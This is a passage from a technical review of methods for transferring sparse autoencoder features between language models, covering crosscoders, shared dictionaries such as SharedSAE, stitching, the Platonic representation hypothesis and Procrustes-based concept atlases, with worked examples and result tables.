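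| Sparsity rule | L0 | Explained variance | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training helped only up to a point. With TopK, about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Removing unstable features hurt reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. The unstable features of different SAEs also covered nearly the same subspace, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 of the true features pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time,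 but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

### What a failed match can show

Suppose 420 of 1,000 source features have a match in a second SAE on the same model, and 300 have a match in the target model's SAE. Of the 700 features without a match in the target's SAE, 580 would be expected to lack one even if the model were the same, so only the remaining 120 suggest a difference between the models.

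Even those 120 could come from a difference in dictionary size. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on the same GPT-2 activations. In the larger SAE, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smaller SAE with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so they carried information it had missed.

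The seed baseline also must use the same measure and the same kind of SAE as the comparison between models. When Lan and colleagues compared two briefly trained SAEs with different seeds on Pythia-70M, the average SVCCA score for the same layer was 0.376. For two ReLU SAEs on a one-layer model trained on children's stories, it was 0.94. A score of 0.4 between two models would be about as high as one could expect in the first setting and poor in the second.

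A successful match is stronger evidence than a plausible label, although a shared seed can inflate match rates. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, which may have made features from neighboring layers easier to match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that few features recurred across seeds in SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, but automatic labels could still score well.

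A more informative test would be to train several SAEs on each model and look only at source features that recur across seeds. If such a feature were missing from every SAE on the target, the models would probably differ, or at least the target would represent the concept in a less accessible way. Joint training avoids much of the problem. Ognev and colleagues found that features in the shared dictionary correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as the best-matched features from separate SAEs.

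### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Researchers often attribute successful transfer to models converging on the same representation of the world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, as neural networks grow and learn from more data, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. If this is right, transferring features should get easier as models improve.

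Their main evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. For each image, they found the 10 nearest images according to a vision model, and for its caption, the 10 nearest captions according to a language model. The score is the average fraction of image-caption pairs that the two lists share. Better language models had higher scores.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that this test detects only coarse similarity. With so few images, a car's nearest neighbor may be the only other vehicle. With 15 million images, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. The score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, so the two models went from agreeing on more than one of an image's ten nearest neighbors, on average, to agreeing on almost none. Newer language models also stopped following the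 upward trend on reasoning benchmarks.

Two papers defend the hypothesis. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) attributes part of the low agreement to details specific to each caption, and uses several captions per image to correct for them. Caption quality does matter, but Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions stopped helping at 100 to 250 words, and a clear gap remained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation up to a rotation if their data show the same world and their training pairs relate the same states of it. The theorem covers networks trained to predict one view's representation from another's, so it doesn't establish this for models trained to predict the next token.

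The criticism is less damaging for transfer between language models than it first appears. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of models of the same type stayed well aligned as the collection grew. Six language models from different families also ranked the similarities between captions within an image category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports that, for models trained separately on different languages, a rotation alone could recover one model's activations from another's, and every pair aligned better than shuffled controls. This is strong evidence, because a rotation can't stretch or discard anything. Still, agreement about which texts are similar doesn't show that the models share individual features.

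The choice of layers can also exaggerate similarity. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) notes that studies of the hypothesis commonly report the highest similarity score over all pairs of layers. For models with 12 and 26 layers, that is the highest of 312 scores, so the random baseline should also be the highest of 312.

### Linear maps at the output

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) tested whether one language model's final activations can produce text through another model's output head, the matrix that turns activations into token scores. They fitted an affine map on 4,000 examples without changing either model. Qwen2.5-7B connected to Llama-3-8B's output head answered 68 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 70 for Qwen alone.

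Success depended heavily on the tokenizers. Among 23 pairs of larger models, the fraction of matching tokens correlated at 0.90 with the quality of the generated text. Source models under 2 billion parameters failed even with identical tokenizers. The tokenizer result makes sense because two models that predict the same next tokens from their final activations must represent much of the same information there in a linearly readable form, though they may have computed it differently.

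Gorbett and Jana then repeated the test at other depths. Mapped activations from a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the models gave 0% accuracy, while those from the last layer gave 70% from Qwen to Llama and 58% in the other direction. They conclude that the compatibility is a property of the output space and is not evidence of shared reasoning.

The final-layer result supports that caution, but the zeros are weak evidence about the middle layers. The test sent mapped middle-layer activations straight to the output head, skipping the layers that would normally process them. Even a model's own middle-layer activations may give poor text when read this way. Chen and colleagues' hybrids are a fairer test of whether middle layers are compatible because they kept the receiving model's later layers, and these hybrids could still predict text.

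### What a successful map proves

A stitch can succeed even when two networks represent very different things. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, stitched models trained on different tasks and types of data, and even clustered random noise, into image classifiers. Suppose the noise forms ten clusters, one for each handwritten digit. The stitch only has to send each cluster to a point that the later layers classify as the right digit. The classifier will then be accurate even though the noise contains no information about loops or strokes.

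*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the standard test is at fault because it doesn't check whether the two models are insensitive to the same changes in their input. It proposes testing compatibility in both directions. It also warns that stitches trained on the final output can be too lenient, while stitches trained to match activations can be too strict because they penalize errors that don't affect later layers. It instead proposes training the stitched model to reproduce the receiving model's activations in the layers after the join.

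The noise example is a weaker objection to the stitches Chen and colleagues used for SAEs, because those stitches had to predict the other model's activation on every token, and ten clusters could predict at most ten different activations. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests a useful control for any stitch, which is to fit one from a randomly initialized network and see how much the stitch learns by itself. With language models, this control may do fairly well, since even a random transformer's activations carry information about which token is present. Only improvement over the control would count as evidence that the trained models learned similar things.

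The results also depend on how hard the test is. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) reports linear maps that picked the right text from 32 options 70–97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. Each map had up to 4.2 million parameters fitted to 128 texts. Testing on new texts guards against memorization, but with so few options, matching the general topic could often be enough. Koepke and colleagues found the same weakness in small image collections.

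Even when a linear map predicts very well on a hard test, this shows only that one model's activations contain the information needed to predict the other's, and the two models' features can still differ. Suppose the source has one feature for legal text, while the target has separate features for contracts and court rulings, and the source feature's strength is exactly the sum of the other two. A linear map can then predict the source feature perfectly from the two target features. But if the target features are independent and have equal variance, the source feature's correlation with each is only 1/√2, or about 0.71. One-to-one matching would pair the source feature with only one of them, and the label "legal text" would be too broad for that feature.

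## Training one dictionary on several models

Matching separately trained SAEs leaves many features unmatched. The alternative is to train one shared dictionary on several models at once. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each feature is the same unit in all of them, so no matching is needed. A feature can still mean different things in different models, and the training methods differ mainly in how they try to prevent this.

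### The crosscoder

In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder, which describes activations from several layers or models with a single set of feature strengths. Let x and y be two models' activations for the same token. Each model has its own encoder (E and E′) and decoder (D and D′):

f = ReLU(Ex + E′y + c)

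x̂ = Df + b

ŷ = D′f + b′.

The crosscoder adds the two encoders' scores before applying ReLU, so a feature has one strength per token, not one per model. The models can have different widths. The loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (the sum over features of fᵢ(‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖)),

where dᵢ and d′ᵢ are feature i's decoder directions in the two models.

Decoder vectors can have any length here, and their lengths indicate which model uses a feature. If dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the decoder vectors of feature i for the two models, its relative decoder norm is ‖d′ᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖). A value near 0.5 means the feature contributes about equally to both models' reconstructions, while a value near 0 or 1 means it contributes to only one.

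This works because the penalty adds the lengths of the two vectors. Suppose d has length 1 and d′ has length 0.1. The sum is 1.1, so keeping d′ adds 0.1 to the penalty. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors concatenated into one, it would be about 1.005, and keeping d′ would add only 0.005. Adding the lengths therefore pushes weak directions to zero. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that the concatenated version does not produce model-specific features.

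Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative decoder norm: one shared by both models, and one of 4,000 to 5,000 features specific to each model. A shared feature's two decoder directions nearly always pointed the same way. Most model-specific features were hard to interpret.

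### Shared features that look model-specific

The same penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1, and its true direction has length 1 in the chat model but 0.2 in the base model. With λ = 0.4, a base decoder direction of length ℓ contributes (0.2 − ℓ)² + 0.4ℓ to the loss, which is lowest at ℓ = 0. The feature then appears to be chat-only, although the base model has a weaker version of it.

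The second is splitting one shared concept into two features, one for each model. If both features fire with strength 1 and have directions of length 1, the penalty is λ(1 + 1), the same as for one shared feature, so sharing the feature does not lower the loss.

To detect shrinkage, Minder and colleagues take the direction of a feature that looks chat-only and find the multiple of it that best explains the crosscoder's error on the base model. They divide that multiple by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near zero means the base model lacks the feature. A similar ratio, calculated on the reconstructions instead of the errors, detects splitting. When they trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, 3,176 features looked chat-only, but most failed these tests.

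The problem largely disappeared when Minder and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest n × k features across a batch of n tokens. BatchTopK doesn't penalize short decoder directions, and splitting a concept into two features would use two of the n × k places instead of one. They also added chat-only features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first few tokens of a response, against 6% for the other half. With the L1 penalty, ranking features by decoder length didn't identify the ones that mattered. A "chat-only" label from an L1 crosscoder is therefore poor evidence that a feature can't transfer.

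Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compare how much removing a feature would affect each model's performance on a task, instead of relying on decoder lengths.

### Crosscoders for models from different families

Even when no features are mislabeled, the dictionary's limited size favors shared features. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues point out that a shared feature incurs twice the sparsity penalty of a model-specific one but also reduces the error in two models, so if it is worth learning at all, its net benefit is twice as large. A model-specific feature therefore has to explain more in its own model to be learned. In their experiments, model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated text.

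One remedy is to designate some features as shared in advance. Each shared feature has the same decoder direction in both models and 10–20% of the usual sparsity penalty. The lower penalty lets these features fire often and represent much of what the models have in common, so the other features can be more specific. Designating about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared was enough to make most of the model-specific features interpretable. Sharing a decoder direction makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned version, because they have nearly the same coordinates, but not for unrelated models.

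*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply crosscoders to models with different architectures, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Its crosscoder design reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. A feature reserved for Llama has no decoder direction in Qwen, so it can't help reconstruct Qwen's activations. Each shared feature has a separate decoder direction in each model.

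The shared features did transfer some information between the models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features whose Llama directions were most similar to it, and averaged those features' Qwen directions, weighted by similarity. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single feature in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original direction, so the crosscoder hadn't simply learned that direction as a feature.

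The reserved features included one in Qwen for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. But reserving a feature for one model doesn't prove that the other lacks it. On artificial data with known features, this design found more of the model-specific ones than an ordinary crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. That may suit a safety audit, where missing a difference is worse than checking a false alarm. For someone deciding which labels to reuse, the reserved features are candidates for further testing.

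### USAE and SPARC

A crosscoder computes its features from all the models' activations together, so using it on one model means running the others too. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (USAE), avoid this by encoding each batch with one randomly chosen model. Each model's decoder then reconstructs that model's activations from the shared code, and training updates the chosen model's encoder and decoder. They trained 6,144 features on three image models, DinoV2, SigLIP and ViT. On average, the features fired on the same image patches in all three models 27–34% of the time, depending on the model, and the most important features did so more often. Only 23–38% of the features had a close match in an SAE trained on one model alone. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that joint training finds features that separate training may miss. That is possible,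 but even two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model would be expected to differ somewhat.

Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, instead make the models use the same features on every input. SPARC adds up each feature's scores across the models, picks the k features with the highest totals, and uses them for every model. Each model keeps its own strengths for those features. A second loss trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations. On DINO and the image and text parts of CLIP, 84.4% of SPARC's features were active in all three, compared with 45.3% for USAE. No SPARC feature was active in only one or two, which follows almost automatically from choosing the features jointly. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also report a concept-overlap score of 0.80, against 0.22 for USAE, and attribute the gap to the joint choice. These scores don't show whether one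 model would choose the same features by itself.

### Aligning text across tokenizers

SharedSAE, the method of Ognev and colleagues, combines joint selection with training for use on a single model. It also has to handle the different ways that language models from different families split text into tokens, a problem that image models don't have. One tokenizer may have "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9".

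Ognev and colleagues align tokens across several models by extending a procedure that Jiralerspong and Bricken used for two. The procedure moves through every model's tokens in parallel. If the next tokens contain the same text, it matches them. Otherwise, it starts a window at each model's next token and keeps adding a token to whichever window contains the least text until all the windows contain the same text. Training then uses the activation at the last token of each window. In the example, that token is "1989" in one model and "9" in the other, where each model has first processed the whole number.

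The comparison ignores capitalization and spacing. In 93% of windows, each model had just one token. If a window grows beyond 16 tokens without a match, the procedure drops the rest of the passage. This happened in 9 of about 11,500 passages, mostly because of long strings of digits or scripts such as Khmer. The text was English, so the procedure would probably fail more often on a Khmer corpus.

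### Choosing features by vote

Each model's encoder gives a nonnegative score to every feature in the shared dictionary. SharedSAE divides each model's vector of scores by its norm, adds the results across models, and keeps the k features with the highest totals. The division matters because typical activation norms differed by three orders of magnitude across the four models tested.

This invented example has two models, four features and k = 2.

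| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's scores | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Model B's scores | 100 | 0 | 200 | 200 | |
| Sum of raw scores | 102 | 2 | 201 | 200 | 3 and 4 |
| Model A's votes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | |
| Model B's votes | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | |
| Sum of votes | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 and 3 |

With raw scores, model B's larger values determine which features are selected. Model A keeps only feature 3, its weakest active feature, which accounts for 1/9 of its total squared score, while B keeps 8/9 of its own. With normalized votes, each model keeps 5/9 of its total squared score. Normalization affects only which features are selected, so the decoders still receive strengths of 2 and 1 for model A and 100 and 200 for model B.

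When Ognev and colleagues removed the normalization, Gemma received 93% of the total vote. But reconstruction worsened only modestly, with average explained variance falling from 93.0% to 91.9% of the figure for SAEs trained on each model separately.

Selecting features jointly doesn't train the dictionary to work when features are selected using one model alone. So on half of the training steps, SharedSAE picks one model at random and uses only that model's top k features for all the models. When features were selected using Gemma alone, the dictionary explained 72.7% of Gemma's variance with this method and 15.5% without it.

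### Reconstructing one model from another

Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation, first from that model's strengths and then from each other model's strengths. Before passing one model's strengths to another model's decoder, SharedSAE rescales them by the ratio of the two models' score lengths. In the example, A's scores have length 3 and B's have length 300, so A's strengths of 2 and 1 become 200 and 100 before entering B's decoder. B's own strengths for these features are 100 and 200, so the reconstruction from A's strengths will usually be worse than the one from B's own, and training will push the two models' relative strengths closer together.

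The full loss is

average own-model error + average cross-model error + (1/32) × auxiliary loss,

where each error is ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², and the auxiliary loss revives dead features. The division by ‖x‖² stops the model with the largest activations from dominating the loss. The rescaling is essential, and cross-model reconstruction failed completely without it. But it requires the target model's score length for every token, which isn't available if only the source model is running. A learned constant for each model can replace it, at some cost in accuracy.

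### Results on four language models

Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 features, with 128 active at a time, on the residual streams of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, about 85% of the way through each model. The table gives averages over the four models. "Loss recovered" is the share of next-token performance that the reconstruction restores, compared to replacing every activation with the average one.

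| Method | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, one model choosing alone | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, one model choosing alone | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

SharedSAE is close to the dedicated SAEs on both measures. The gap is wider on a stricter measure, the divergence between the model's predictions before and after the replacement, which averaged 0.330 for SharedSAE and 0.274 for the dedicated SAEs. SPARC's average is low mostly because of Gemma, where it explained 0.251 of the variance, compared with 0.73–0.75 for the other models. With all four models voting, SPARC's average rose to 0.732.

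All of these dictionaries were trained on only 3.9 million text positions, repeated up to 64 times, while Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens. The comparison between methods is fair in this respect, but the dedicated SAEs here may be weaker than those in a public suite, and sharing a dictionary could reduce performance more at that scale. SharedSAE has as many parameters as four separate SAEs, so it can only save effort by having its features labeled once instead of separately for each model.

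To measure agreement, Ognev and colleagues selected features for each model independently on new text, then correlated each feature's strengths between models. The median correlation was 0.785. For SAEs trained separately on different models, the best feature matches had a median correlation of 0.428, and even two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds reached only 0.770. On a typical token, 59 of the 128 selected features were shared by all four models, compared with about 3 expected by chance.

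SPARC's median correlation was zero under the same conditions, but this exaggerates its failure. When features were selected separately for each model, only about 7,700 SPARC features were active for Gemma, compared with 23,000 to 31,000 for the other models. Many of those were rarely active, which pulled the median to zero. Among the features that were also active for Gemma, correlations were 0.74–0.77.

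### Comparison with affine stitches

The shared dictionary outperformed affine stitches by a fairly large margin. With an early version of the dictionary, one model's code explained an average of 0.726 of the variance in another's activations, compared with 0.610 for a stitch between the two models' activations.

This comparison probably favors the dictionary. A stitch receives only the source model's activation, while the cross-model scores use the target's score length on every token. In the main scores, the target also influences which features are kept. In a separate test, replacing the token-by-token rescaling with a learned constant reduced cross-model explained variance from 0.602 to 0.545. The dictionary would still beat the stitch after a drop of that size, but the drop doesn't account for the target's influence on feature selection.

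A stricter test selected features using one model alone, then used a fixed scale to convert that model's code for the decoder of another model, the target. Inserting the decoder's output into the target recovered 94% of the next-token loss on average, compared with 95–97% for the target's own code. But the divergence from the target's original predictions roughly doubled, from 0.27–0.32 with its own code to 0.45–0.65 with the converted code, so the two codes are far from interchangeable despite the similar loss.

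### Whether the labels carry over

Ognev and colleagues tested labels on 100 features. A language model described each feature from the text with the strongest joint vote, and an automatic evaluation scored how well the description fitted the feature in each model. A label passed if it scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one model, and only 17.2% of the shared labels did. Those that passed averaged 0.850 for clarity across all four models. The score for whether the feature affects the model's output as described was much lower, at 0.207.

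A blind test gave a more favorable result. Ognev and colleagues had separate labels written from each model's strongest examples, and all four labels described the same concept for 88 of 90 features. But they had drawn most of these from features that many models used and whose strengths correlated well. The test shows that labels transfer for good candidates, and the 17.2% is a better guide to how many features in the dictionary have a clear automatic label.

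### Attaching a model to the frozen dictionary

The labels are more valuable if they also apply to new models. To add a model, Ognev and colleagues freeze the original encoders and decoders and train only an encoder, a decoder and biases for the new model. The original models jointly determine which features are used in half of the training steps, and the new model alone determines them in the other half. Stored character positions are used to align the new model's tokens with the original text windows, so the original activations don't change.

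They first left out each of the four models in turn, trained a dictionary on the other three, and attached the model left out. Choosing features alone, the attached models reached 97–98% of the explained variance of dedicated SAEs, which appear to have also trained for only eight passes over the data. The attached models reached about 94–96% of the explained variance of the fully trained SAEs in the table above. Attaching each model took less than 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

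The method also worked on Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces most of its standard attention blocks with a different kind. Explained variance was 0.779 when training included steps that selected features using the new model alone, and 0.349 when it didn't. The chat version of Llama-3.2-1B and Tencent's Hunyuan-1.8B both scored slightly higher with the shared dictionary than with their own dedicated SAEs. The attached models' feature strengths correlated with the original models' about as well as if all of them had been trained together. Direct evidence that the features' meanings carried over is limited to six features, whose strongest examples Ognev and colleagues compared across models.

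### Agreement that training forces

Training directly rewards much of this agreement. Joint voting inflates the correlations, and under it SPARC's median is higher than SharedSAE's (0.937 against 0.901). Results with selection by one model alone are more informative, but SharedSAE is also trained for that case.

The high correlations between models come partly from the training objective. When Ognev and colleagues removed the cross-model error from the loss, the median correlation fell from 0.874 to 0.698, and the number of a feature's 50 strongest examples shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10. Each model's reconstruction of its own activations hardly changed, so a dictionary can describe all four models about as well with much less agreement between them.

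But training can't make an encoder detect something that isn't in the activations. Each feature's score is a linear function of one model's activation, and the agreement held on new text, including Wikipedia, where the median correlation was still 0.72. This is good evidence that largely the same set of features can be read linearly from all four models, but weaker evidence that each model divides information into those features. An encoder can add several of a model's directions together, so a single shared "legal text" feature could hide that one model represents contracts and court rulings separately.

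The same caution applies to features that seem to be missing from a model. After checking the raw scores of the most likely candidates, Ognev and colleagues found only 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, that responded in just one model. The loss rewards features that help to reconstruct every model, so one would expect a low number even if each model had many features of its own. Those features could be in the variance that the dictionary doesn't explain.

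The arrangement of the decoder directions is more independent evidence, because the loss doesn't reward similar arrangements across models. The SVCCA score was 0.34, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, and the RSA score was 0.31, compared with 0.00. The shared features are therefore arranged somewhat similarly across models, but much less similarly than the correlations suggest.

Ognev and colleagues argue that attaching new models answers the objection that training forces the models to agree. It does show that the dictionary can work for models other than those it was first trained on. But the new encoder is still trained on features learned from the original models, so training also produces part of its agreement with them. Attaching a randomly initialized transformer, the same control as for stitches, would show how much agreement the method can produce by itself.

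## Attaching a new model to an existing dictionary

SharedSAE attaches a new model by training a full encoder and decoder for it around the frozen dictionary. Two other approaches are lighter. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri and colleagues fit a single matrix between the new model and an already labeled SAE. Kim and colleagues fit a pair of linear adapters that connect the new model to a common activation space, where one SAE serves every connected model.

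### Describing one model in another's features

Puri and colleagues use a Gemma Scope SAE as their reference, which they call a Concept Atlas. It reads the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and has either about 16,000 or about 65,000 automatically labeled features. The target models are GPT-2, three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Ministral-8B and three versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Both models process the same 500,000 sentences, about 15 million tokens, which is a tiny fraction of what training a Gemma Scope SAE takes. The two models may split a sentence into different tokens, so Puri and colleagues keep only the highest value of each feature in each sentence. If a chess feature has values 0, 7 and 2 on three tokens, its value for the sentence is 7. This avoids aligning tokens, but it loses the information about where in the sentence the feature fired.

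The pooled values form two matrices, S and C, each with one row per sentence. S has a column for each coordinate of the target model, which can be a residual-stream coordinate or a neuron (one internal unit of an MLP block), and C has a column for each atlas feature. Puri and colleagues use S and C to compute a translation matrix T, whose rows each describe one target coordinate as a weighted mix of atlas features.

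To search the target model, a user writes a concept query, which is a list of weights on atlas features. For example, the user can set every feature with a chess-related label to 1 and the rest to 0, or run example sentences through Gemma and average the feature strengths. Each target coordinate's score is the cosine similarity between its row of T and the query. For an atlas feature labeled "Chess-related terminology and figures", the best match in one block of Llama fires on commentary about White's tactical threats. The scores can also serve as a steering direction.

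### Orthogonal Procrustes

Puri and colleagues compared five ways to compute T, and orthogonal Procrustes worked best. *Rotate2Think* (2026) gives the standard form of the problem. If A and B are matrices whose rows are paired activations, the task is to find the matrix W that minimizes

‖B − AWᵀ‖², subject to WᵀW = I.

The constraint allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve every length and angle. The squared error expands to

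‖B‖² + ‖A‖² − 2 trace(MWᵀ), where M = BᵀA,

so minimizing the error means maximizing the last trace. Peter Schönemann published the solution in 1966. The singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ splits M into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, and the best W is UVᵀ, which leaves out the stretch. For example, if M has rows (0, −3) and (1, 0), it stretches one axis threefold and makes a quarter turn. The Procrustes solution has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the quarter turn alone. In practice, one subtracts the average activation from each side first.

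An atlas usually has more features than the target has coordinates, so T isn't square. Puri and colleagues require its rows to be perpendicular and of length 1. *COMPOT* (2026) derives the same formula for non-square matrices, but the derivation relies on the map preserving lengths, which is possible only from the narrower space into the wider one. Puri and colleagues map in the other direction, from atlas features to target coordinates, so the formula still maximizes the trace but may not minimize the squared error.

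Leaving aside centering and scaling, three of the five methods differ only in what they do with M = SᵀC:

- covariance: T = M = UΣVᵀ
- orthogonal Procrustes: T = UVᵀ
- plain regression: T = M(CᵀC)⁻¹.

Covariance keeps the stretch, so the few patterns that vary most across sentences can dominate every row. Regression can give very large weights to features that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron follows a common atlas feature with weight 1, and a rare feature fires once, with strength 0.01, on a sentence where the neuron happens to be 0.5 higher than the common feature predicts. Regression can fit the difference by giving the rare feature a weight of 50. The neuron's row becomes (1, 50), and its cosine similarity with a query for the common feature is 0.02. Under Procrustes, every row has length 1, so no weight can exceed 1.

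Some evidence also suggests that rotations are a natural choice. *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) notes that separately trained embedding spaces often align through a nearly orthogonal map. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), Procrustes has aligned the later layers of image networks trained from different random starting points as accurately as an unrestricted linear map. But both results concern spaces of the same kind. There is less reason to expect a rotation between a model's neurons and SAE features, so the limit on the weights is probably the more important advantage here.

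### Finding the right neuron

The main retrieval test used 454 neurons from one MLP block in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 sentences from an existing description of it. Puri and colleagues ran these sentences through Gemma and its SAE, averaged the feature strengths to make a query, and checked how highly the original neuron ranked for that query. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by each neuron's rank. Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or 0.58.

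| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Average probability given to the right neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Average over each neuron's top sentences | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Covariance | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Plain regression | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random ranking | 0.015 | 0.002 |

A score of 0.97 is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The random score of 0.015 is what 454 candidates would give, so the ranking apparently left out the rest of the block's 14,336 neurons. Puri and colleagues also kept only neurons with reliable descriptions whose sentences activated them most strongly. Procrustes makes the rows perpendicular, so it gives every neuron a distinct description even if two neurons respond to much the same thing.

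The queries also came directly from sentences, so this test didn't involve the atlas labels. A test closer to reusing a label translates a single atlas feature into the target model, then checks whether the sentences that activate the original feature rank highly along the translated direction. On the same Llama block, the average precision was 0.49 for Procrustes and 0.17 for regression, with 0.046 expected by chance. Individual labels therefore transfer much less reliably than you would expect from the retrieval score.

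The gap between Procrustes and regression depends heavily on how many sentences Puri and colleagues used to fit the map.

| Sentences | Procrustes, mean reciprocal rank | Regression, mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 50,000 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 100,000 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 250,000 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| 500,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The methods perform equally well at 10,000 sentences, but regression's performance collapses beyond that, even though more data normally reduces overfitting. Rare features may be the cause. In a small sample, many atlas features never fire and can get zero weight. In a larger one, more of them fire a handful of times, which is enough to give them large, unreliable weights. Puri and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, would be a fairer comparison.

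Ognev and colleagues used ridge regression in their own version of the method, and it beat Procrustes throughout. They mapped Gemma-3-1B's activations into Qwen3-1.7B's, applied Qwen's encoder and decoder from a shared dictionary, and mapped the result back. With ridge regression, the reconstruction explained 69.2% as much of the variance in Gemma's activations as a dedicated SAE did, compared with 98.4% for SharedSAE's trained adaptation. Their test measured reconstruction, which puts Procrustes at a disadvantage because it can't stretch the activations. Procrustes looks like a good choice for searching a model by concept but a poor one for rebuilding its activations.

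### The Universal Activation Bus

Kim and colleagues' Universal Activation Bus represents every model's activations as a shared vector of 3,072 numbers. They built it from four source models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B) and attached OLMo-2-7B afterward. The activations come from the residual stream halfway through each model, at points in the text where all four source tokenizers end a token.

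An activation enters the shared space in three steps:

1. Standardize each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1, then whiten the result.
2. Multiply by the model's encoder adapter, a matrix that outputs 3,072 numbers.
3. Pass those numbers through a small nonlinear network that all the models share.

A second shared network, the model's decoder adapter and the inverse of the whitening turn the shared vector back into an activation.

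Whitening removes correlations between coordinates and gives every direction about the same variance. Suppose two standardized coordinates have a correlation of 0.8. Their variance is 1.8 along the diagonal where they rise together and 0.2 along the perpendicular diagonal. Whitening divides the components along these diagonals by √1.8 and √0.2, so both end up with variance 1. In ordinary stitches, squared error favors the directions with the most variance, and whitening removes this bias. To avoid magnifying directions that barely vary, Kim and colleagues add 1% of the average variance to each direction's variance before dividing.

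Each source model's shared vector is trained to reconstruct that model's whitened activation and those of the other models. The loss also includes a term that is lower when two models' vectors for the same text are closer to each other than to vectors for other texts.

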